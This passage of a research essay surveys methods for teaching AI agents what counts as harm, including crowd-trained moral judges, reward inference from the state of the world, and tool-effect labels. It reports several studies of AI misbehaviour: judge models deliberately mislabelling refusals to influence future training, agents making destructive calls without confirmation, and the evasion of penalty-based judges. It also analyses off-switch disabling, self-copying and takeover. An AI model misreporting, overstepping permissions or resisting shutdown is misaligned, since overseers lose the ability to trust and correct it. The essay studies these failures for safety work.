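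Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3 per cent of the 8,094 combinations. The failure rate was 6.1 per cent for descriptions of social class and wealth, and zero for gender. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi seems to have treated the first wording partly as a question about how the world is, so a model can repeat an existing injustice because the prompt describes the present.

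### The objection to averaging

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that better data wouldn't fix Delphi, because averaging moral judgments is a category error. They contrast this averaging with a contest the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, which anyone could check by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check an average moral judgment. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model that learned from those views could present discrimination as acceptable.

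They also argue that moral views improve through dissent. Slavery in the United States once had wide public support, and a model trained on judgments from that time would have labelled it acceptable. People can't argue with a statistical summary as they can with a neighbour who defends an unjust practice, and no individual crowdworker is responsible for its verdicts. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the critique, calls such models dangerous because they close off this debate.

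Another of their objections matters particularly for a harm judge. Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad" and told Mormons not to drink coffee. The first is a health risk and the second breaks a religious rule, but neither is obviously immoral. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend mixing these kinds of judgment by citing psychologists who find no clear line between moral and conventional norms. That may be reasonable for a study of everyday judgment, but a robot deciding whether to intervene has to know whether "bad" means that someone will get hurt or that someone will disapprove.

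Delphi's creators replied in July 2022, when they revised their paper under the title *Can machines learn morality?* They say Delphi describes what people think and doesn't prescribe what anyone should do. They ask readers to interpret its verdicts like the results of the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views in many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They also oppose using Delphi to make decisions for people.

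The comparison with a survey supports using Delphi as a research tool, but not as a harm judge. A survey doesn't stop anyone from telling Alice about her father, but a harm judge's veto turns a prediction of what raters would say into a rule about what the robot may do. The journal version lists among Delphi's useful applications guiding agents away from harmful actions in text games, where a description of American opinion already serves as a rule for the agent.

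Talat and colleagues would avoid this by building safety into machines directly. Seat belts prevent injuries without understanding ethics. But engineers could design seat belts because they knew what kind of injury to prevent. An agent needs a harm judge for the damage nobody thought to list, and that judge has to rely on someone's view of what counts as damage.

### Adding written rules to the crowd

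In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues concede that crowd judgments aren't enough. They base their argument on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could find moral principles by studying many people's judgments of particular cases. By 1971 he had concluded that ethics must "work from both ends", meaning that principles of justice can also overrule popular judgments.

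The researchers tried this with a system called Delphi-Hybrid. It rewords the situation, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It also applies ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert. It then decides which verdicts to keep by maximizing

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if not. For each pair of conflicting verdicts, xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the system keeps both. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdict on the whole situation or a rewording of it, and 1 for a verdict on part of the situation or one from a rule.

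Suppose Delphi labels genocide acceptable if it creates jobs but labels a reworded version unacceptable. The phrase "performing genocide" also gets a negative verdict, and two rules forbid the act. Keeping all five verdicts scores 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. Dropping the favourable verdict loses 3 points but gains one for each of the four conflicts it resolves, so the score is 6 + 4 = 10. The system therefore drops it, and a majority vote among the rest gives the answer "wrong".

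Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the public website, and 2 per cent less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its verdicts are also easier to trace to a particular rule or part of the situation. But the researchers chose both the rules and the weights. They say that using Gert's rules isn't an endorsement of his theory and that other rules would work too. Whoever writes the principles therefore has some of the influence that the raters had.

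### A bias towards doing nothing

People often judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models show this bias more strongly than people do. They gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 participants from a representative American sample. The models endorsed inaction more often than the participants did, even when acting would have helped more people.

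A second study, with 474 people, compared different wordings of the same dilemmas. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice, while people's answers were fairly stable. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

To see how the two biases combine, suppose a judge would be evenly split on the father's fall if it had neither bias. Suppose also that omission bias makes it 20 percentage points more likely to recommend silence, and that the other bias makes it 20 points more likely to answer "no".

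| Question | Chance of answering "no" | Chance of recommending silence |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot tell Alice? | 90% | 90% |
| Should the robot keep the fall from Alice? | 50% | 50% |

A designer can cancel the bias towards "no" by asking both questions and averaging the results. The average chance of recommending silence is 70 per cent, so the omission bias remains.

The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed strong forms of both biases, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier attributes the biases to what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. The comparison covers only one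 model family, but it suggests that raters can create a bias that wasn't in the original training text. A rater may reasonably prefer a chatbot that doesn't recommend drastic action, without wanting a household robot to leave someone lying on the floor.

For side effects, such a bias leads to two kinds of error. One is blocking useful interventions. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the fall caused a hidden injury, and leaving it untreated would do 50 units of harm. Telling Alice removes that risk but does 2 units of harm to her father's trust. Telling her is then better by

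0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3 units

A judge that marks down every action by 4 units compared with doing nothing will recommend silence. It will also block every other intervention whose net benefit is below 4 units.

The other error is letting harm happen through neglect. In Krakovna and colleagues' example of the open house door, a biased judge might see nothing wrong with leaving it open while the wind knocks over the vase. Even an unbiased judge can miss such harm, because a veto usually applies only to the actions an agent proposes. If the robot proposes to carry on cleaning, nobody asks the judge about the father. A designer could reduce this problem by including "do nothing" among the options and having the judge compare their consequences. Tests like CAVE-bench, where leaving things alone is always right, would also have to change because they reward the bias.

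### Countries, languages and groups

Delphi's verdicts fit some countries better than others. It correctly predicted that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but wrongly called it okay in Qatar. It also called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the views of part of the American population and aligns less well with some other cultures, including those of non-English-speaking countries. In a family that expects children to manage their parents' health, hiding the fall from Alice might be the more serious wrong. A high score on American labels wouldn't show whether a judge can recognise this.

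Language can also change a model's verdict. Gemini, for example, judged the same advice differently in English and Hindi. Such tests show that a model's judgments are inconsistent, but only people who speak the language and know the culture can say which verdict suits them.

Newer models differ in their biases. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models four kinds of ethical dilemma involving protected attributes, the personal characteristics that discrimination rules cover. Over 50,400 trials, every model showed significant biases, but their preferences varied with the type of model and the dilemma. Open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. Replacing the model that judges harm could therefore change whom the robot protects, even if its instructions stayed the same.

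Models may also exaggerate a view that people hold mildly. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested an older generation of models on dilemmas about driverless cars. Like people, the models preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to make more uncompromising choices than people did. One possible reason is that a model can turn a divided opinion into a uniform answer. If 60 per cent of people prefer an option and a model always chooses it, the model matches the majority but doesn't reflect how divided people are.

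### Keeping the disagreement

Suppose 100 people rate the robot's plan to tell Alice on a scale from −10 (very harmful) to 10 (very good). Eighty are younger adults, and all of them give it 3. The other 20 are elderly people who live with their children. Fifteen of these give it −10 and five give it 2.

| Record | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One average | 1 | Fifteen people object as strongly as the scale allows |
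| Distribution of ratings | 80 at 3, 5 at 2, 15 at −10 | All the objections come from the people in the father's position |
| Average of the affected group | −7 | Five of the 20 would want their children to know, and Alice has an interest too |

A majority vote loses even more information. If three random raters from this population judge the plan, there is only a 6 per cent chance that at least two will object, so the label will nearly always be "acceptable". With five raters, there is a 44 per cent chance that none will object, which would make the case look uncontroversial.

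Delphi's creators used several of these approaches. They took majority votes in their human evaluations, but for an improved version, Delphi+, they kept raters' conflicting answers in the training data. When they tested Delphi-Hybrid, they reported results separately for situations on which all five raters agreed and those on which they didn't. They didn't record the age or gender of the people who evaluated Delphi's answers, so nobody could use those ratings to learn what an affected group thought.

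To record the affected group's views, someone must first decide who is affected. Alice may have to look after her father if he falls again, so her interests count too. The group's ratings may also reflect adaptive preferences, for example if elderly people have learned not to make a fuss. An average of elderly people's ratings is only a guess about what one of them wants. Alice's father has already told the robot what he wants, which is better evidence than the ratings of 20 strangers.

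The distribution is most useful for deciding when the robot needs more information before judging an action. If nearly everyone rates the action as harmful, the robot can avoid it. If most people mildly approve and a few object strongly, it should find out whether the person in front of it is one of those who object. In this case, it could tell him it is worried about an injury and ask whether he would let Alice know himself.

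### What a language model offers in return

Despite these problems, a language model can judge cases that the other sources of evidence don't cover. The father's fall left no trace in the kitchen, and the robot may never see anyone keep or break this kind of confidence, but a language model has been trained on text about privacy, old age and head injuries.

People can also ask a language model for its reasons. Claude Haiku's explanations, for example, showed that it objected to language models giving financial advice, so a developer who disagrees with that policy knows what to change. RLSP can pick up a landlord's preferences from a building without ramps, but it produces only a negative weight on ramps, without a reason. However, a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. One check is to change the fact it cites and see whether the verdict changes.

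Correcting a judge through labels takes a lot of work. For Delphi+, the researchers collected about 200,000 new answers to questions from the public website, which reduced the error rate in the human rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. A developer can revise a written principle much faster, for example by adding that the robot shouldn't pass on health information against someone's wishes unless that person is in danger. If the developer publishes the principle, Alice's father can read it, object to it and know whom to hold responsible, which partly answers Talat and colleagues' complaint about Delphi. The model still has to decide whether a fall like his counts as danger, using the same training text and human ratings.

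## How can the sources be combined when each is incomplete?

The state of the world, people's conduct and a language model's judgment miss different harms, so a robot that uses all three should miss fewer. To combine them, it has to work out what each one implies about the same reward function.

### Treating each source as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, offers a common form for this. It treats anything a person does that reveals her preferences as a choice among options, even if she never consciously listed them. A designer specifies the set of options C and a "grounding" ψ, which translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of choosing option c:

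P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Here r is a candidate reward function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better options. If β is 0, she chooses at random.

| Evidence | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route Alice could have taken | The route itself |
| Switching the robot off | Press the button or leave it alone | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |
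| Stated reward | Every reward the designer could have written | The behaviour it produces where the designer tests it |
| State of the world | Every state Alice could have left | All the pasts that end in that state |

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the places the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer chooses between a reward for reaching the door and one that also penalises broken vases, and tests both only in rooms without vases. The robot behaves the same way with either, so leaving out the penalty is no evidence that the designer is indifferent to vases. If a vase had stood in the robot's path during testing, a designer who cared about it would have kept the incomplete reward only 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for one who didn't. The omission would then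 favour indifference by about 41 to 1.

The state of the world fits the framework less well. RLSP adds up the probabilities of possible pasts, so a past that makes no sense for Alice hardly counts. The framework instead averages the reward over all the pasts that end in the observed state, weighting them equally. If a sensible past has a reward of 0 and a silly one has −10, the average is −5, although Alice would almost certainly have followed the sensible one. A designer can avoid this by keeping RLSP's own likelihood and combining it with the likelihoods from the other sources.

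### Multiplying the evidence

If the observations are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Likelihood ratios multiply too. In the earlier vase calculation, a whole vase after one trip was 0.982 / 0.269 = 3.65 times as likely if Alice cares about it. Suppose the robot also consults a harm judge, which calls breaking a vase harmful in 90 per cent of cases where the owner cares and 10 per cent of cases where the owner doesn't. A verdict of "harmful" has a likelihood ratio of 9. Starting from even odds, the robot gets

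3.65 × 9 ≈ 33 to 1

which is a probability of 0.97 that Alice cares.

In a case study, Jeon and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence to narrow down the possible rewards for a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They began with a stated reward that worked in two training environments, but many of the rewards consistent with it produced bad behaviour in two others. After they added one improved movement and one comparison between two movements, every remaining reward produced the right behaviour in all four environments.

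Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) combines six kinds of feedback and suggests that different sources could correct one another's biases. *MAVRL* (2026) reports that learning one reward from several kinds of feedback at once improved the inferred reward and the resulting behaviour. But the last two papers used synthetic feedback, and *MAVRL* leaves the systematic biases of real people to future work. Their results don't show how well combining feedback works when several sources share a bias.

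### Counting one custom twice

The figure of 33 to 1 assumes that, once the robot knows whether Alice cares, the judge's verdict and the state of the room have nothing else in common. They may have a great deal in common. Suppose there is a general custom of keeping vases whole. Alice may follow it without caring about her vase, and the judge may have learned it from text written by people who follow it too. The correct calculation is

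combined ratio = 9 × P(whole | "harmful", cares) / P(whole | "harmful", does not care)

If the judge outputs "harmful" only where the custom would have kept the vase whole anyway, the two probabilities on the right are equal. The room then adds no evidence beyond the verdict, so the combined ratio is 9 and the probability that Alice cares is 0.90. A partial overlap would give a ratio between 9 and 33.

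The difference between 0.97 and 0.90 rarely matters for a vase, but the error from treating dependent sources as independent grows with the number of sources. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 100 to 1 against Alice caring about some object, and five judges all say that damaging it is harmful. If the judges are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 9⁵, or 59,049, and the robot becomes 99.8 per cent sure that she cares. If all five repeat one custom, the ratio is only 9, and the probability that she cares is 8 per cent.

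Overlap of this kind is likely because the same people often arrange the rooms, follow and enforce the norms, write the training text and label the examples. For example, a building without ramps, neighbours who never ask for them and a language model judge trained on landlords' advice could all reflect the preferences of people who don't need ramps.

A designer could measure the overlap by collecting cases in which the judge's verdict is "harmful" but the owner doesn't care, and counting how often the object is intact anyway. Leaving the room's history out of the judge's prompt would also help. If the prompt includes "the vase has stood here unbroken for years", the verdict may be based on evidence that RLSP has already used.

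Independence can also fail when Alice chooses how to correct the robot. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava and a person who could either redirect it or switch it off. When every available redirection led through the lava, the person usually switched the robot off. A robot that considered the redirections she hadn't chosen became more certain that lava was bad. But if the person chose between redirecting and switching off at random, this reasoning made the inferred reward worse. The reasoning doesn't apply to the state of the room, because Alice didn't arrange the room to send the robot a message.

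### When the sources disagree

Multiplying likelihoods can also produce false confidence when two sources conflict. Suppose one source puts the weight on a broken vase at −5 and another at 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The product of the two bell curves is centred at −2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The robot is now more confident than it would be with either source alone, but its estimate is almost impossible according to both.

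Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that when two sources conflict about what a person wants, at least one model of the person is wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in to temptation. They propose that the robot should become less certain about what she wants, and their algorithm spreads probability over rewards that lead to behaviour between the two extremes. In a toy environment, the algorithm struck a good balance between caution and being informative enough to act on.

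They also want the robot to treat behaviour that both sources support as settled, so that it doesn't have to ask, for example, whether to use soap on the dishes. They acknowledge that this could cause problems if both sources support something undesirable. This is especially likely when the two sources share a custom.

### When the task requires a change

RLSP's bias towards the initial state s₀ conflicts with any task that requires changing that state. The simplest response is to add the specified reward, weighted by λ, to the inferred reward, as Shah and colleagues did. This works even if the two rewards use different features, but sometimes no value of λ gives the right behaviour.

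Suppose Alice asks the robot to clear a table for dinner. The specified reward is 3 for clearing it carefully and 4 for clearing it quickly, which breaks a vase. The inferred reward subtracts 1 for every object moved and 5 for a broken vase. With n objects on the table, the totals are

do nothing: 0

clear carefully: 3λ − n

clear quickly: 4λ − n − 5

With six objects, the robot clears the table carefully if λ is between 2 and 5. With 20 objects, it does nothing if λ is below 6.25 and breaks the vase if λ is higher. A weight low enough to protect the vase is too low to make moving all the objects worthwhile.

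Centring RLSP's prior on the specified reward doesn't help, because this assumes Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she gave the robot. She gave the robot a task because she wanted something in the room to change, so the two rewards should differ in predictable ways.

The proposal to separate Alice's past task from her background conditions would work better here. If the robot drops the penalty for moving objects and keeps the one for breaking the vase, it clears any number of objects carefully as long as λ is above 0 and below 5. But the robot would have to know which positions matter. If the 20 objects are groups of pieces from an unfinished jigsaw puzzle, Alice may want them to stay where they are, and the robot will scramble them. Shah and colleagues didn't implement this separation, so for now the robot may have to ask her.

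### When a question is worth asking

In the earlier decision about the vase, breaking it was worth −5 if Alice cared and 0 if she didn't, and the detour reduced the reward by 1. Let p be the probability that she cares. Without asking, the robot can expect to lose 1 by taking the detour or 5p by going straight, so it picks the smaller loss. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it takes the detour only when she cares and loses p on average. The value of asking is therefore

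min(1, 5p) − p

| Probability that Alice cares | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 |

If an interruption leaves Alice 0.05 units worse off, the robot should ask at 0.90 but not at 0.97. A robot that counts one custom twice would therefore skip a question it should ask. The value of asking never exceeds 1, because the robot can always take the detour instead. Asking is more valuable when the only careful alternative is to abandon the job.

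Jeon and colleagues propose that the robot choose the kind of feedback it expects to provide the most information, after subtracting a penalty for any human time it takes. In their gridworld tests, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. The most informative answer isn't always the most useful. An answer about the vase provides the most information when p is 0.5, but it is most useful when p is 0.2, because the robot is then undecided about what to do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that questions should be relevant and timely, so a robot baking a cake shouldn't stop to ask what colour to paint the walls.

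They also suggest a rule for when to pause. For each action a, the robot averages over the rewards it considers plausible:

Impact(s, a) = average over r of max(Q_r(s, no-op) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

The penalty measures how much the action would reduce the robot's ability to satisfy each of those rewards later. Earlier impact penalties discourage the whole plan if any step has a large impact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the robot picks its next action, so it can start clearing the table and stop before it throws away a card that Alice might want to keep. They hadn't built an agent that combined this rule with learning from questions, partly because existing methods for planning under an uncertain reward took too much computation.

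### Filling one source's gaps with another

RLSP needs a list of features, which a language model could propose. This appears untested as of October 2026, but researchers have tried something similar in imitation learning. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) uses a language model to select the parts of a scene that matter for a task. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) adds an estimate of the person's preferences to the prompt, because the scene and instruction may not contain enough information.

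Both methods identify features relevant to the task, but side effects usually involve features the task leaves out. A vase doesn't matter for reaching the door, so a language model that selects only relevant features could remove it from the list. For RLSP, the designer would have to ask the language model what the robot might damage on the way.

A language model could also supply the prior that RLSP needed to protect the vase in the far corner. Conversely, the state could provide evidence that the language model misses. The model may judge that moving a stack of cards is harmless, while RLSP could infer from the effort of building the stack that somebody wanted it there. Neither combination appears to have been tested. Both would make double counting harder to avoid, because a model's judgment shouldn't count as new evidence for a prior that came from the same model.

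Rohin Shah has suggested using inverse reward design during training and then giving RLSP the resulting range of rewards as its prior. He thought this would be hard to test, because the existing environments used to test inverse reward design weren't ones that people had shaped to suit themselves.

A designer can also use each source for a different purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work that uses one kind of feedback to learn the objective and another to learn safety constraints. The designer then doesn't need a weight λ to balance them, although a mistaken constraint can still prevent the system from completing the task.

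### What a designer can declare outright

Some constraints don't need to be learned at all. A calendar program's developer knows which of its functions delete an event. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a test environment called EffectWorld, in which every software tool has one of four labels:

- **Pure** tools only compute something, such as the date of next Friday.
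- **Read** tools look at data without changing it.
- **Write** tools make changes that the agent can correct later, such as moving an event.
- **Destructive** tools do something irreversible, such as deleting an event, paying for an order or sending an email that people will read.

Each tool also has a list of the data it reads and writes, and a label showing whether repeating a call would duplicate its effect. A checker replays the agent's calls and applies three rules. The user must confirm a proposal before any destructive call, the agent must read data before changing it, and the agent must not repeat a call that would duplicate an effect, such as creating an event. The checker finds violations without a language model or human labels. It also marks a task as failed if the agent changed anything outside the goal.

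Kovalenko and Redchych tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 498 office tasks. It made 94 destructive calls without confirmation and changed unrelated items in 10 per cent of the tasks. After they trained it on examples of correct behaviour, its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent, and one version made no violations. On a harder set with new kinds of office task, success rose from 52 to 81 per cent and violations almost disappeared.

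The model's habit of asking first didn't carry over well to 547 online shopping tasks with 17 tools it had never seen. The table shows results for several versions of the training.

| Training | Tasks completed | Destructive calls without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Correct examples | 83% | 24 |
| Correct examples, with effects shown in the tool descriptions | 84% | 19 |
| Correct examples, plus declining when a tool is missing | 78% | 42 |
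| Correct examples, plus declining when the available tools don't fit | 74% | 64 |
| Correct examples, then pairs of good and bad actions | 67% | 5 |

The trained models completed more shopping tasks in some versions, but most of them asked for confirmation less often than the untrained model. Kovalenko and Redchych think the models had tied the habit of asking to the names of the office tools. Showing the tools' effects in their descriptions helped only a little, and the fall from 24 violations to 19 may be chance. Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after training. Their untrained versions had completed at most 14 per cent of the shopping tasks, so some of them may have had fewer opportunities to make an unconfirmed call. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might transfer the habit better.

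Weak transfer matters less if a program outside the model blocks every destructive call until the user confirms it. The program needs only correct labels, and it works the same way for a calendar and a shop. But today's labels are often too coarse. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools that found labels were common but didn't describe precisely what a call would do.

Confirmation also protects people only if they notice what they are confirming. EffectWorld's simulated user agrees to every proposal it recognises, including one to delete the wrong event, and the checker counts that deletion as confirmed. Labels are harder to apply in Alice's house, where "step forward" is harmless in one place and breaks a vase in another.

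## Would learned notions of harm restrain a highly capable agent?

Suppose Alice's robot earns 10 units for finishing a task, and there is a 20 per cent chance that she will switch it off first. If being off earns nothing, the robot can expect 8 units, or 10 if it disables the switch. For a task worth R units, disabling the switch adds 0.2R, whether the task is sorting books or picking apples. Extra money, tools or computing power would also make most tasks more likely to succeed. Researchers call these instrumental incentives, because the agent gains from something that is only a means to its goal. A designer can create both without mentioning switches or money in the specified reward.

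A robot that can barely find the door can't act on these incentives, but a highly capable agent might. To be restrained, the agent would have to have learned a penalty for disabling the switch that, in this example, outweighs 2 units of reward.

### Options that nobody has had

RLSP can't supply that objection if Alice could never have disabled the switch herself. Let the feature d be 1 when the switch is disabled and 0 otherwise, with weight θ_d. In every past that Alice could have lived through, d is 0, so θ_d·d adds nothing to the value of any of her actions. The likelihood of the observed state is therefore the same for every value of θ_d, and only the bell-curve prior, with standard deviation σ, affects the estimate:

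∂/∂θ_d [ln p(s₀ | θ) + ln p(θ)] = 0 − θ_d/σ²

This is zero only when θ_d = 0, so RLSP gives a disabled switch a weight of exactly zero. The best weight would still be only about −0.001, with σ = 1, if Alice had a thousand occasions to disable the switch and an indifferent Alice would have had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on each. The robot protected the far-away vase once it no longer knew where Alice had started, but that uncertainty would not help here, because she could not have disabled the switch from any starting point.

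The state might still provide some evidence. If the robot's model includes Alice buying and fitting the switch, her effort suggests that she wants a working one, as with the house of cards. But a capable agent could leave the switch intact and copy itself to another computer, and the state of Alice's room provides no evidence about whether she would object to that.

Most methods that learn constraints get no evidence for a ban if none of the paths they predict would break it, because the likelihood ratio in favour of that ban stays at 1 however long the robot watches. CoCoRL is an exception, because it rejects any behaviour outside the range of what people have done. If its features include the number of switches disabled, that number is zero for every demonstrator, so the agent may not disable one. The same rule would stop the agent from making a medicine that nobody had made before.

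Language models are more promising here because people have written about honesty and permission in general terms. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes two sets of rules that developers wrote for their models. Under Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's models should not secretly sabotage tasks or deceive the people they work for, and should behave the same way whether or not anyone is observing them. The Model Spec forbids OpenAI's models to pursue additional goals of their own. An agent that secretly copied itself to avoid the switch would break these rules, even if their writers had never thought of that option.

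### Penalties that need no precedent

Impact penalties don't depend on what people have done. If an agent permanently disables its off-switch, it can no longer reach any state where the switch works, so a penalty on lost options applies whether or not anyone has done this before. Turner and colleagues' agent had no data about people and still left its off-switch working.

A measure of options can also create an instrumental incentive, as it did when agents took the sushi off the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues show that a bonus for keeping future tasks possible can have the same effect. By the same reasoning, a robot that Alice is about to switch off has a reason to stop her, because it cannot do future tasks while it is off.

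Their remedy is to give credit only for future tasks that the agent could also have completed after following a default policy, such as doing nothing. They prove that if each action has only one possible outcome,

W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀)

Here W is the total bonus when there is no task reward, π is any policy and π′ is the default. The agent can't increase its bonus by interfering. But if doing nothing ends with the robot switched off, hardly any future task earns credit, so the robot has little bonus to lose by disabling the switch. Almost nothing would then offset the 2 units of task reward.

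Rohin Shah doubts that the two best-known impact measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, would work for a powerful agent at any penalty size. He worries that a small penalty won't prevent a catastrophe, a large one will prevent useful work, and a medium one may have both faults. In the battery test, the penalty prevented useful work on a small scale when the penalised agents let the train stop. It would far more often obstruct an agent asked to do something new and valuable.

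### Searching for what the penalty misses

If a designer adds a penalty for disabling the switch, an agent may choose the most similar plan that doesn't trigger the penalty, according to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. For example, it might copy itself to another computer.

Errors in a learned penalty make such plans easier to find. Suppose a harm judge's ratings are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. An agent considers plans that are all equally harmful, with a true rating of −4, and picks the one the judge rates best.

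| Harmful plans the agent considers | Average rating of the plan it picks |
|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 |
| 10 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | +0.9 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. With a million plans to choose from, the agent finds one that looks mildly beneficial, although it does as much harm as the others. The example assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but similar plans would probably get similar ratings, which would slow the search. Errors would also raise the ratings of some harmless plans, so a harmless plan would usually win if it earned as much task reward. The danger is greatest when the harm itself increases task reward, as it does with the switch.

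Two results described earlier fit this pattern. Lindner and colleagues' simulated cheetah tended to stop balancing when trained thoroughly on the inferred reward. In some of Eiras and colleagues' tests, text written to deceive a judge caused it to accept every harmful answer. Neither study involved a highly capable agent planning around a penalty, so they show that the weakness exists but not how far such an agent could exploit it.

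A capable judge can introduce a different kind of error. Lynch and colleagues gave language models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. They asked these judges only whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". They also told the judges in the prompt that developers would use records with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

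Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls. When the prompt instead said that developers would discourage behaviour labelled "compliant", the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect behaviour it considered right.

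A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model stopped giving either label. Four models from other developers gave wrong labels in 1 to 14 per cent of calls under the original definition. The researchers had chosen records that involved values Claude models often defend, so these results aren't a fair ranking of developers. But a designer who uses such a judge to train an agent can't assume its answers are neutral.

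### Following norms instead of maximising a score

Shah doesn't present RLSP as protection against catastrophe. When he explained this online, a reader objected that preventing catastrophe was the main purpose of impact measures, and asked which part of an AI system would prevent it if RLSP didn't. Shah replied that the answer depended more on the rest of the system. If forced to choose, he would make RLSP part of an AI that follows human norms and therefore does nothing too extreme. He added that RLSP solves none of the theoretical problems with such an AI, and that he couldn't explain how his observation about the state of the world would lead to safe AI.

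Shah's case for following norms starts from the modest goal of building AI that doesn't do so much damage that people can no longer learn from their mistakes and build better systems. Such an AI wouldn't need to know everything people value. People would remain in charge and use it to make better decisions and develop technology faster. Shah thinks norms may be easier to learn than values, because people manage to learn their society's norms but struggle to say what their values are.

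An agent that follows norms also doesn't have to maximise anything it has learned. Norms usually leave many acceptable ways to do a job, and the agent can take one that is good enough. This makes it safer than a maximiser with the same judge, because it doesn't search for plans that the judge overrates. In the example above, a single plan with a true rating of −4 has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being rated above zero, but an agent that searches a million such plans for the best rating will almost certainly find one rated above zero.

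*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also questions whether alignment means learning a utility function for a machine to optimise. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of safety will have to come from agents that refuse to go rogue out of virtue or duty, even if they don't share people's long-term aims. Their motives needn't resemble human ones, as long as they behave safely whenever they actually have a chance to cause harm. The essay acknowledges that an agent with some long-term goals might still look for a harmful plan that its rules don't exclude.

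One reader argued to Shah that the norm of letting people say whatever they like, and encouraging them to be interesting, works because nobody is interesting enough to do much damage. An AI with superhuman skill could follow that norm and produce text that people were unable to stop reading. Shah agreed that this could be a problem and compared it to new technologies that require new norms. He thought an agent would very likely find ways around fixed norms, but that norms might work if they changed as fast as the world did.

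Drawing on the study of human societies, Hadfield (2025) similarly argues in *Alignment is social* that static documents such as constitutions aren't enough, and that AI systems should adapt to the shared judgments by which a society keeps revising its norms. But a very capable agent could influence those judgments. If it persuaded people to accept the copying of AI systems, a method that tracks current norms would classify copying as permitted.

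Nobody has a settled way to build an agent that follows norms. Shah concedes that following norms isn't obviously an optimisation problem, but developers mostly train agents by optimisation. An agent rewarded for seeming to follow norms may learn only to seem to follow them. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, an older essay, predicts that training increasingly powerful agents on human feedback and automated rewards will eventually lead to an AI takeover, even if developers test for unintended behaviour and train it away. The essay doesn't call a takeover inevitable, because developers might become worried enough to change their methods.

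### Knowing a norm and keeping it

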